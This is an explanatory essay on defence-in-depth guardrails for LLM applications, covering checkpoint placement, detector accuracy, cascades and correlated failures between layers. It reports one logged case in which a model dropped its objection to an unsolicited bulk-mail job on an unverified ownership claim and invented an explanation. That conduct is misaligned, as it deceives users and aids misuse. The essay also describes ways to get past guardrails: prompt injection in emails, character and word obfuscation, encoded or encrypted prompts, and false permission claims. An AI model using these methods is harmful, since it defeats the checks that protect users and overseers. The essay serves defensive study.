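# Why AI guardrails need independent layers of different types

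## What guardrail layers are and where they sit

In software built on a large language model, a guardrail is a check outside the model's own training that can block or change an input, action or output, or escalate the decision, usually to a person. The most familiar guardrail is a filter that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Many developers add others, such as a check on the actions that the model proposes. Several guardrails on one application form a stack, and each one is called a layer or control. Security engineers call this defence in depth. A second layer is worth adding only if it stops attacks that the first lets through. Whether it does depends on where the two layers sit, how each makes its decisions and how the developer has combined them.

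Two common safeguards fall outside the definition. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and developers write system prompts, which are standing instructions on what the model should avoid. Both make bad behaviour less likely, but neither can block an action once the model has selected it. Microsoft calls prompt instructions useful but unenforceable, because they are in the same stream of text as the user's words, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's additions. The company wrote this when announcing its Agent Control Specification, an open format for placing checks around AI systems that act through tools.

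### Where a check can stand

A company might use a language model as an office assistant that reads the company's email, searches its documents, calls tools and writes replies. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to it. An employee might ask the assistant to find the printing firm's latest invoice, compare it with the contract, and write back with a payment date.

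The employee's prompt is the earliest place for a check. An input classifier is a trained model that labels text as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. It would correctly label this prompt as safe.

Next the assistant fetches the invoice email and the contract. The employee wrote neither, and the email came from outside the company. Suppose somebody has hidden an instruction in the email to send the whole contracts folder to another address. Only a check on retrieved material receives that text, because the filter on the employee's input covers only what the employee types.

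The model cannot send mail by itself. It produces a structured request with the name of the tool and the values to use (recipient, body, attachments). A tool gate inspects this request before ordinary software carries it out. Microsoft's announcement describes a similar case, in which an email agent must not write to external recipients. A short rule reads the recipient field before the mail tool runs and denies any outside address. That rule would also block the office assistant's mail to the printing firm, so a list of known suppliers would work better. The assistant may repeat this process several times, reading a result and proposing another call, before it finishes.

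An output filter can then check the answer before it reaches the employee or another program. The last place for a control, which is easy to overlook, is the chat window that displays the answer. Displaying an answer can itself send data, because many interfaces fetch images and link previews automatically, and a web address can carry information to whoever runs the server. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic fetching among the ways private data leaks. It also describes EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious document in a company email led to user data reaching the attacker's server without any action by the user. A control in the chat window limits which addresses the interface may load or send data to, whatever the answer contains.

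Products divide the route differently. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five, including one for retrieved documents and one for the course of the conversation. The Agent Control Specification lists eight, including the agent's start-up and shutdown. The research system in *MAS-Guard* (2026) also runs a check when a new tool registers itself. This makes sense because the model reads the tool's description, which an attacker may have written. None of the three product lists has a separate point for what the interface loads after the answer has left the agent.

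The hidden instruction in the invoice is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker places in material the model reads in order to redirect what it does. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give content that its developers trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and the distinction affects where a check should go. In a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and the harm lies in the content, whereas in an injection the user is often the victim and the hidden instruction may ask for something innocuous in itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. A recommendation for interview contains nothing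 for a dangerous-content filter to flag. Prompt Shields, a Microsoft detector, checks for the two kinds of attack separately. It checks the user's input for attacks by the user, and checks both that input and what tools return for instructions planted in documents.

### How a check decides

Developers can choose where a guardrail sits separately from how it works. At any of the places above, they can install a fixed pattern, a trained classifier, an LLM judge or a permission. Microsoft (2026) presents its specification as a way to choose the kind of guardrail at each checkpoint.

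Fixed patterns are the simplest guardrail layers. Nanobrowser, one of six open-source agents that Kim and colleagues examined, recognizes card numbers and email addresses by their format and removes them before the text reaches an outside model provider. Such rules are fast, give the same result every time and work well for text with a regular format. But David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases to catch attacks written in ordinary language, because there are endless ways to reword them. A rule also checks only what its author thought to include. AutoGPT, another of the open-source agents, compared shell commands with a list of permitted ones but checked only the first word, so any command chained after a permitted one also ran.

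A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a score. It is less reliable on material unlike those examples. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes an input check that keeps agents to their assigned jobs, compared a fine-tuned classifier with three alternatives. The classifier did well on agents in its training data but worse on new ones, and it needed periodic retraining as an agent's job changed. The developers chose an LLM judge instead. An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a text or an action is safe, or in this case whether a request falls within the agent's job.

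Kim and colleagues report that judges of this sort generalise better than small classifiers but take more time and computing. They are also language models, so text written by an attacker can manipulate them in some of the same ways as the model they protect. OpenHands, a coding agent in the same survey, has the same model propose a tool call and rate its risk, and requires user consent when the rating is high. A hidden instruction that has already redirected the model may therefore also distort the rating.

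A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise harmful requests from the main model's internal activations instead of the text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing a prompt. Because the model has to compute them anyway, a probe adds little computation, though fitting one requires access to the model's internals. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites recent classifiers that combine probes with staged checks to gain robustness with less computation.

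Permissions restrict a model's actions without judging what any text means. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default runs shell commands in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that can access only the working directory and has no network connection. A command that needs more access has to wait for the user's approval. The sandbox's limits stay the same however an attacker words an instruction. David C wants designers to put more effort into permissions, and repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Applied strictly to the office assistant, the rule would protect the contracts folder from the printing firm's email. But it would also stop the assistant from opening the contract after reading the invoice, which is the job the employee gave it. Permissions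 and fixed patterns make up the rule layers of a stack, which are the controls that don't call a model.

Few working systems have guardrails in all these places. All six agents in Kim and colleagues' survey had some guardrails, but each had gaps. The three coding agents had none on their inputs and relied on limiting actions and asking the user. The three web agents had some filtering of inputs or outputs but no step for human approval. Many of the guardrails that were present covered only part of their task. All six agents were changing quickly, so the gaps may have closed since.

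### Misses, false refusals and thresholds

A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and a false refusal is a harmless case that it blocks. Classifiers, probes and many judges return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the layer blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals.

Akinrele and Gowda measured this trade-off by training several detectors on 694 prompts, including RoBERTa-base, a small language model often used for classification. They then tested each detector on new prompts from the same public collections and on 768 prompts, half harmful and half ordinary instructions, from collections not used in training. The table shows RoBERTa-base's misses, averaged over three rounds of training.

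| Share of harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts missed, familiar collections | Harmful prompts missed, new collections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.9% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 41.8% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 37.0% |

In both columns, misses fall as false refusals rise. The right-hand column is the better guide for an application whose attackers do not draw on public test sets. In that column, a tenfold rise in false refusals removes only about a third of the misses. The familiar test had only 40 harmless prompts, too few to measure a 1% false-refusal rate accurately. Akinrele and Gowda also took these rates from the test results themselves, so a developer who must set the threshold beforehand cannot count on achieving them.

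Most real traffic is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can block far more harmless texts than hostile ones. Suppose the office assistant handles 10,000 texts a day and ten are hostile. At the 1% setting, given the miss rates on the new collections, the filter would catch about four of the ten and stop about 100 harmless texts. At the 10% setting, it would catch about six and stop about 1,000 harmless texts. Few offices would tolerate that for long, so deployed filters tend to run at settings with few false alarms, and their miss rates at those settings matter most.

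Rule layers have no score to adjust, but they still produce false refusals. For example, a list of approved suppliers will block the first payment to a new supplier.

### Veto stacks and cascades

Developers join layers in two main ways, and the results differ by a factor of nineteen in the simplest example.

In a veto stack any layer can block. Harm passes only if every layer misses it. Give two layers a miss rate of 10% each and suppose that they fail independently, so that a miss by one gives no information about the other. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that gets past both, is then

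0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

In a cascade a cheap first check decides what the second one receives. Whatever the first check clears goes straight through, and the second, slower check makes the final decision on the rest. Harm passes if either misses. The first check clears 10% of attacks, and the second then clears a tenth of the remaining 90%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, or 19%.

So the cascade misses nearly twice as many harmful cases as the slow check alone. Developers build cascades anyway, because the slow check runs on only a fraction of the traffic and because a cascade makes fewer false refusals. If each layer wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, again independently, the veto stack refuses 9.75% of them and the cascade refuses 0.25%.

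Both figures depend on how independent the layers are. If the two layers missed exactly the same attacks, either arrangement would miss 10%, so overlap raises a veto stack's miss rate and lowers a cascade's. Whatever the overlap, a veto stack never misses more than its best layer would alone, and a cascade never misses less than its worst layer would alone, provided the layers don't change how each other work. But one layer can interfere with another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a sanitiser, a layer that strips suspicious text, removing safety instructions that a later guardrail relied on.

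Many cascades let the first check block outright as well. *Persona Guardrail* tested a design in which a quick comparison with stored examples settles the clear cases and forwards the doubtful ones to a language model. Say the quick check clears 10% of attacks, blocks 60% and forwards 30%, and the language model misses a tenth of those: 13% get through. The first term still dominates, because nothing later in the chain can recover an attack that the quick check has confidently cleared. (The developers found that this design improved accuracy but passed it over, since it meant maintaining two systems.)

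A diagram labelled "two layers" may show either arrangement, and some stacks contain both. *MAS-Guard* runs its specialised checks in parallel, which resembles a veto stack. Before that, eligibility rules choose which checks apply to each event. To save model calls, the rules skip events that seem irrelevant or trusted, so an event skipped by mistake passes through no layers at all.

### The case for layering

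Microsoft (2025) describes defending against injected instructions with measures to prevent them, tools to detect them, and limits on the damage, such as user consent and deterministic blocking, in case the others fail. The reasoning behind such a design rests on five factual premises about the particular stack, and a stack can satisfy some but not others.

1. **A lone filter will miss some attacks.** The table above bears this out for one classifier. David C's argument is more general: a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so there may never be a complete fix of the kind that database software has for its own injection attacks.

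2. **Other layers miss different attacks.** The invoice email shows how this could happen, since a tool gate can stop a message to an unknown address even when the text that prompted it looked ordinary. Two classifiers trained on similar examples might well miss the same email.

3. **Every action meets the layers.** Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, start from the point that a control can judge only the actions that cross its position, and an agent's code may open a network connection that never passes the tool gate. Settings can leave gaps too. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model instead of adding to it, so a developer who configures both has one layer in force.

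4. **An attacker cannot easily defeat all the layers at once.** The 1% above describes attacks that arrive without regard to the defences. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defences it meets, can keep trying, and needs to find only one route that works.

5. **The cost in false refusals is bearable.** Every layer with a veto brings its own false refusals, and escalating doubtful cases to a person has a price as well: Kim and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests wear users down until they approve risky actions without looking.

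## Why disguised attacks get past a single input classifier

An input classifier and the model behind it process the same prompt separately, so the classifier protects the model only if both recover the same meaning. An attacker can use obfuscation to disguise a request so that the main model can decode it but the classifier cannot. The classifier cannot refuse all odd-looking text, because harmless users also make typos, write slang, paste code and ask questions in Zulu.

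### Four causes of a miss

A classifier and a model can start to process the same text differently at the first step, when software turns the text into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Different models have different tokenizers. *GradEscape* (2025), a paper on detectors of AI-written text, uses the sentence "Different LMs possess different tokenizers" as an example. The tokenizer of BERT, a small model from which developers have built many classifiers, cuts "tokenizers" into three pieces, while GPT-2's cuts it into two.

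Such differences rarely matter in ordinary prose, but small changes in spelling can replace most of the tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the example "This is a string, or is it?", which the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 model splits into nine tokens. Changing a few capitals produces thirteen tokens, only four of which ("a", "or", the comma and the question mark) occur in the original. A person reads both versions the same way. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that language models also still understand text split into tokens in unusual ways, but that such text can evade a safety classifier.

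A classifier can also fail on text it receives in full if its training included nothing similar. Suppose a developer trains one on English hotel reviews to tell pleased guests from angry ones. Its score for a complaint in Zulu would be little better than a guess. The main model may understand the complaint easily because its training was far more varied.

The gap in training need not be that wide. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a small Russian and English classifier that they trained partly on text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language. At first their training examples and test examples converted a handful of letters differently, and an early build missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in this disguise. Once they had made the conversions agree and rebalanced the disguised examples, the classifier missed 12.5%. (They made both changes before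 measuring again, so the drop can't be credited to the letters alone.)

A disguised attack can get past an input filter when the main model can decode text that the filter cannot. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet, for example, turns "cat" into "dbu", which a reader must decode to understand. Every prompt passes through the filter, so developers keep it small and fast, while the main model can spend much longer on the same text. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) tested requests written in a simple code. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through, and the main models decoded and answered them. With a code this simple, the filter lacks a decoding step more than computing power, since an ordinary program can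 try every shift of the alphabet in an instant.

Finally, an input classifier can miss harmful meaning that is absent from the text it checks. The meaning may be spread across several messages. For example, someone might plan a surprise party through an assistant by ordering a cake in one message, booking a room in another, and asking in a third how to keep Anna at work until seven. A filter that checks each message separately would not detect the plan. The missing part can also be in the model's answer, or appear only when a tool processes the text. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (August 2026) reported that researchers at Adversa AI had sent both systems encrypted instructions, which the models' own code tools decrypted after the input check had cleared them. The attack still worked on Grok when Adversa published it, but worked less and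 less often on Gemini.

These causes need different fixes. Cleaning up unusual characters, adding training examples or installing a decoder may each help against some disguises, but none of them lets an input filter detect a meaning that arises only after it has checked the input.

### Six detectors against altered text

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, measured how much less often six detectors caught attacks that had been disguised. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks using twenty methods. Twelve changed characters, for instance by substituting lookalikes or adding accents. The other eight mainly changed words, by swapping in near-synonyms or adding small misspellings, and adjusted the changes according to the detector's response.

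The table gives the share of injections that each detector labelled harmless, averaged over the methods. Azure Prompt Shield is the Microsoft detector called Prompt Shields earlier.

| Detector | No disguise | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 15.8% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
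| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |

The left-hand column matters for reading the other two. Protect AI v1 missed most injections before anyone disguised them, so changing characters accounts for only about 16 points of its 77%. Vijil's detector and Meta's caught nearly every plain injection and then missed most of the ones with altered characters, which is much clearer evidence that the disguise did the damage. (The undisguised rates fit the 650 attacks from which Hackett and colleagues selected their 476, so differences of a point or two between columns mean little.)

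Protect AI v2 was the best at resisting attacks that changed characters, while Meta Prompt Guard was the best at resisting those that changed words. If either detector could block an input, the pair would miss no more than the better of the two, so together they would have let through at most about a fifth of the injections with altered characters. However, Hackett and colleagues did not test combinations. They also did not count false refusals, so a detector that flagged every text would have ranked first in their table.

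For jailbreaks with changed characters, the average miss rate ranged from 51% for Protect AI v1 to 92% for Vijil. NVIDIA's NeMo Guard, which was tested only on jailbreaks, missed 73% of those with changed characters and 65% of those with changed words.

Success rates varied as much between methods as between detectors. Deleting characters at random got 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks past the filters, while one method that hides text in invisible characters got everything past all of them. Protect AI v2 resisted most of the other character changes but failed badly against both methods that use invisible characters. Hackett and colleagues suggest that some guards support fewer tokens than the main model or accept shorter inputs, in which case part of the text never reaches the classifier in a usable form.

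In this experiment, an attack succeeded if the detector gave the wrong label, whether or not the main model would then have done what the altered prompt asked. Hackett and colleagues checked that prompts still worked after the changes, but they call for more rigorous measurement, and one of their published examples shows why. A word substitution changed a request for "sensitive" information about a patient into one for "specific" information, and a detector that passes the second version has arguably made no mistake.

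The researchers also found that detectors can share weaknesses. Azure's service returns only a label, which gives an attacker little information, while Protect AI v2 is an open model that returns a score. When the researchers used Protect AI's scores to decide which words to change, seven of the eight word-changing methods got more injections past Azure, by up to ten percentage points. If a company adds a second classifier, what an attacker learned from the first may still help them get past it.

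### Decoding the text, or training on the disguise

One defence is to undo the disguise before the classifier runs. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a decoding step to Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier. Ordinary software looks for Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) and decodes it. If it finds none, it checks for Zulu and translates it into English. If it finds neither, it tries shifting the letters by every possible number of places in the alphabet and keeps the result that most resembles English. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on a tenth of their disguised prompts, which they made by applying ten kinds of jailbreak to 1,879 unsafe requests. Three of the ten kinds were encodings or translations.

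Llama Guard caught 82% of the plain requests and 57% of the jailbreak versions. DecipherGuard caught 94% of the prompts held out from the fine-tuning. It gained most on the disguises it could decode, where detection rose from 3% to 99% for Base64, from 5% to 85% for shifted alphabets and from 33% to 76% for Zulu. False alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%.

Those are big improvements, but fine-tuning contributed more to the overall result than the decoder did. The system caught 76% of the jailbreak prompts with decoding alone, 92% with fine-tuning alone, and 94% with both. The fine-tuning examples contained the same ten kinds of jailbreak as the test, applied to the same unsafe requests. Yang and colleagues did not leave any kind of jailbreak out of training to test whether the classifier would recognise it.

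The false-alarm figure is also limited, because every fine-tuning example was harmful and every harmless test prompt was in plain English. A classifier that had learned to call all disguised text unsafe would score well on both detection and false alarms, but it would refuse an innocent question in Zulu. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how the system handles harmless encoded text, and that its performance against new or adaptive disguises is unknown. They also did not test tool calls or conversations of several turns.

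To train HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues applied eight disguises to both harmful and harmless examples, so that the classifier could not tell them apart by odd appearance alone. Before this training, the small base model missed 93% of the harmful requests in their main Russian test set. The finished classifier missed 11%, but they also changed the prompt and scoring, so the training may not account for the whole improvement.

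HiveTraceGuard-Pro was still less accurate on disguised text, both harmful and harmless. On plain versions of the paired test examples, it missed 4.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the harmless ones. On the disguised versions, it missed 12.3% and wrongly flagged 13.9%. Six further rounds of training data and a change of training objective did not remove the trade-off between these errors. When the classifier caught more disguised attacks, it usually also refused more disguised harmless text. In a comparison of fifteen guards, it missed the fewest disguised harmful requests, at 13%. Many operators would prefer Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a larger guard that missed 15% but flagged only 5% of the harmless requests, compared with 13% for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

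Informal rewording got past HiveTraceGuard-Pro 31% of the time, more often than any other disguise. It was absent from the training set, and it has no code or strange characters for a decoder to find. Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test set and used it during development, so the figures may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. They fixed every disguise in advance, so nobody revised an attack after seeing the classifier's response. They also did not test tool calls or long conversations.

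An approach that takes less compute looks for signs of disguise without interpreting the text's meaning. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the tokenizer as a detector, because encoded text breaks into many more short tokens than normal prose. Yang and colleagues tried a related check that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the threshold to keep false alarms within 1%, but the check flagged 27% of their own harmless prompts and caught only 29% of the jailbreaks. Such checks also have little to detect when an attacker writes normal sentences.

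### The limit on filters outside the model

Developers can keep adding decoders and training examples, but for some models no fast outside filter will ever be enough. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this with a device from cryptography called a time-lock puzzle. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to open it. The version in the proof requires the value of

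r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring a number r, squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers assume that somebody without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers will not speed this up. The sender chose the primes and can take a shortcut. An attacker can therefore set t so that the main model has time to open the puzzle and the filter does not.

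A long string of random-looking digits would attract attention, so in the proof the attacker hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. When a language model writes text, random numbers determine which of several likely words comes next. The attacker has a simple language model write an innocent-looking prompt, but uses the locked message in place of the random numbers. The main model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle to unlock the message, and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

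The argument holds under these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough for their wording to carry a hidden message.
- The filter runs much faster than the main model.
- The filter cannot inspect the model's internals when it checks a prompt, although its developers may have queried the model while training it.
- The filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could refuse everything.

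The third assumption holds for most real filters. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model might as well replace it, which would raise the question of what keeps the filter safe.

The theorem covers every fast filter but only some models, which limits how far it applies to today's products. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers and obeys hidden messages, and they concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". The proof does not imply that a commercial chatbot would extract a puzzle from the wording of a poem request. Ball and colleagues answer that weaknesses that seemed artificial in theory have later done real harm, and they cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which attackers stole over $60 million. That is a fair reason for caution, but Quanta Magazine's claim that the result should hold for any filter-based system goes further than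 the theorem.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit by putting several kinds of filter around existing models and allowing each filter more and more queries. The rate of harmful outputs fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. However, they identified harm by keywords, and some of the filters also relied on keywords. The plateau may therefore partly reflect the limits of keyword matching, and it is weak evidence about stronger filters.

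The theorem may not apply to a check that drops one of its assumptions. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) proposes detecting harm from the model's internal states, as the probes described earlier do, because outside guards have no access to that information. Adding a second text filter after the model is less certain to help, because Ball and colleagues also construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even when the filter has more time than the model. By contrast, a rule that forbids the office assistant to email strangers does not depend on recognising the prompt that led to the email.

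### Attackers who used no disguise

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of attackers' prompt logs. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding in them. Most of the time, saying that the user had permission was enough to get the model to comply.

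Claiming to own the equipment was among the most common disguises. Other attackers described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to find flaws. Some split a risky job over several sessions and files, so that no single request contained all of it. One group built a platform that instructed its agents using neutral verbs instead of the words an attacker might normally use.

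In one logged case, a man was running a bulk-mail operation. The model first objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". When he said the addresses belonged to his own former users, the model withdrew its ethical objection without checking his claim, even though the dataset names pointed to other companies. It then made up its own explanation for those names.

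These logs are good evidence of what some attackers do, but not of how common each tactic is. Talos gives no success rates, and attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than others. Talos also uses "guardrails" for a model's own refusals, so many of the failures it describes may not involve a separate input classifier. The attackers in these logs managed without encoding their requests, but that doesn't show encoding would have failed, because an attacker whose plain request works has no reason to encode it.

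A classroom experiment had a similar result and a similar limitation. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The paper sorts 1,364 conversations by technique. Of its seven families of technique, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate, at 9.4% (13 of 139 conversations). Role-play and fictional scenarios succeeded in 15.1%, and gradually misleading the model over the conversation succeeded in 17.2%. Direct requests that used no technique succeeded in 6.4%. A small model may be unable to decode some disguises, which would make them fail, so the ranking could well be different for stronger models.

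A defence aimed only at encodings would have stopped few of the attackers Talos describes. Even when an attacker does use a code, the classifier still has to recognise the decoded request as harmful, and Llama Guard missed 18% of the plain harmful requests in Yang and colleagues' test. Developers who work only on detecting strange characters leave attackers the easier route of making plain claims. Dropping those defences would still be a mistake, because attackers whose plain claims are blocked can turn to the disguises that defeated Hackett and colleagues' detectors.

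Claims of permission are also hard for any text classifier to verify. An owner and an attacker can both write "This is my server", so more training or computing power will not separate the two cases. The evidence of who owns the server is in an account record or a contract. A tool gate could check the target of a security scan against a list of machines that the customer has proved it controls, and refuse the scan if the target is not on it.

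## What it means for two layers to fail independently

A classifier that reads prompts and a tool gate that checks a list of approved machines work in very different ways, so they may well miss different attacks, but they can also miss the same one. Suppose the list still includes a server that the customer sold last year. A politely worded request to scan that server would get past both layers. Someone has to count the attacks that both layers miss to find out how often this happens, because it can't be determined from the two designs alone.

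Engineers studied this problem long before language models, mostly for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They wrote about programs that fail on an input, but the same mathematics applies to layers that miss an attack.

### Four things "independent" can mean

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that writers on backup systems use the word "independent" too freely. Applied to two guardrails, it could mean any of the following:

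- The layers differ in design. Different people built them, or they use different data or principles. Anyone can check this without running a single attack.
- The layers fail independently. Over the whole mix of attacks, the joint miss rate is the product of the two separate rates.
- The layers are independent once the difficulty of the case is fixed. Among equally hard attacks, a miss by one gives no information about the other. Over the whole mix it still may.
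- The layers' misses tend to avoid each other. Each layer is strong where the other is weak, and the joint miss rate is below the product.

People often assume that layers with different designs fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews earlier proposals for combining guardrails and finds that they were based on how different the parts looked, not on measurements of whether the parts failed on different inputs.

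### The joint miss rate

Call the two layers' miss rates p₁ and p₂. The share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term, p₁p₂, is the rate at which both layers would miss an attack if they failed independently. If each attack is scored 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it, the standard deviation of a layer's scores is √(p(1−p)), where p is its miss rate. The square root in the formula is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, and phi (φ) is the correlation between their scores. Multiplying the two gives the second term, the covariance, which is how far the true joint rate is above p₁p₂, or below it if φ is negative.

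The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged, so it is exact for any two layers that judge the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it no longer describes the stack if one layer rewrites the text before the other receives it.

If two layers each miss 14%, the joint rate at which both miss is 0.0196 + 0.1204φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. A φ of 0.1, which would count as a weak correlation in most fields, raises the joint rate from 2.0% to 3.2%. The relative increase is much larger when misses are rare. If each layer misses 1%, the joint rate would be 0.01% under independence, and a φ of 0.1 makes it about eleven times as high.

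Two layers can both reach a φ of 1 only if they miss exactly the same attacks, which requires equal miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other 20%. Even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one does, they can't both miss more than 5%, and the weaker layer still has misses that the stronger one catches. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, where p₁ is the smaller rate:

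φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))).

The maximum φ for these two layers is 0.46, so a φ of 0.46 means total overlap for this pair but only partial overlap for two equally good layers. For this reason, Yang reports each φ alongside its share of the maximum. Yang's measured values for pairs of guardrails range from about zero to over 0.4. Negative values are limited too. Two layers that each miss 14% of attacks, but never the same attack, have a φ of only −0.16.

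### The same miss rates with different joint rates

Imagine two layers, A and B, that each miss 14% of attacks. For each layer, a fifth of attacks are hard, and the layer misses half of those and 5% of the rest. In one version, the same attacks are hard for both layers, while in the other, no attack is hard for both. In both versions, among attacks that are hard for the same layer or layers, or for neither, A and B miss attacks independently.

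| Group of attacks | Share of all attacks | A misses | B misses | Missed by both, as a share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared hard fifth** | | | | |
| Easy for both | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Hard for both | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5.00% |
| Total | 100% | 14% | 14% | 5.20% |
| **Separate hard fifths** | | | | |
| Easy for both | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Hard for A only | 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.50% |
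| Hard for B only | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | 14% | 14% | 1.15% |

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1.96% for both pairs. The actual rate is more than two and a half times that for the pair whose layers share their hard attacks (φ = 0.27), and below 1.96% for the pair whose layers don't (φ = −0.07). Nobody could tell the two pairs apart from each layer's own miss rate, which is the figure developers usually publish.

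The product would be correct if the fifth of attacks that is hard for one layer overlapped with the fifth that is hard for the other by exactly the amount expected by chance, which is 4% of all attacks. Independent failure therefore requires one specific amount of overlap out of many possible amounts, and there is no particular reason to expect it from two real layers.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates becomes less accurate as more layers of the same kind are added. If a third layer is weak against the same fifth of attacks, the joint miss rate falls only to 2.5%, while multiplying the three rates gives 0.27%. Almost every attack that gets past the first two layers comes from that hard fifth, and the third layer misses half of those.

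### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

The layers that found the same fifth of attacks hard did not copy each other's decisions. Their misses were independent among the hard attacks and among the rest, and their failures were correlated overall only because some attacks were harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that this happens whenever difficulty varies.

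They imagined all the programs that people might write to one specification. In the same way, imagine all the classifiers that companies might train for one job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss attack x. This is the attack's difficulty. Now pick two classifiers at random, separately. The chance that both miss attack x is θ(x) × θ(x), so for any given attack they are independent. To get the joint miss rate, average over the attacks that arrive (E stands for this average):

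E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The equation follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the classifiers' average miss rate squared, which is how often both would miss an attack if they failed independently. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, is zero if every attack is equally hard and positive otherwise. When both classifiers find the same fifth of attacks hard, the average difficulty is 0.14 and the variance is 0.0324, so they both miss at a rate of 0.0196 + 0.0324 = 0.052.

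An attack that one classifier misses is more likely to be a hard one. In the example, hard attacks make up 20% of all attacks but 71% of those that layer A misses. Layer B therefore misses 37% of the attacks that A misses, compared with 14% of all attacks.

The theorem already assumes that the builders work entirely separately, so keeping development teams apart can't remove this kind of dependence. But the theorem describes the average over many pairs, so a particular pair might have no misses in common.

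Even when most inputs are easy, a second layer may not help much if failures are concentrated in the few hard ones. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every possible program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the single-program rate by itself would give 0.0034%, about a hundred times too low.

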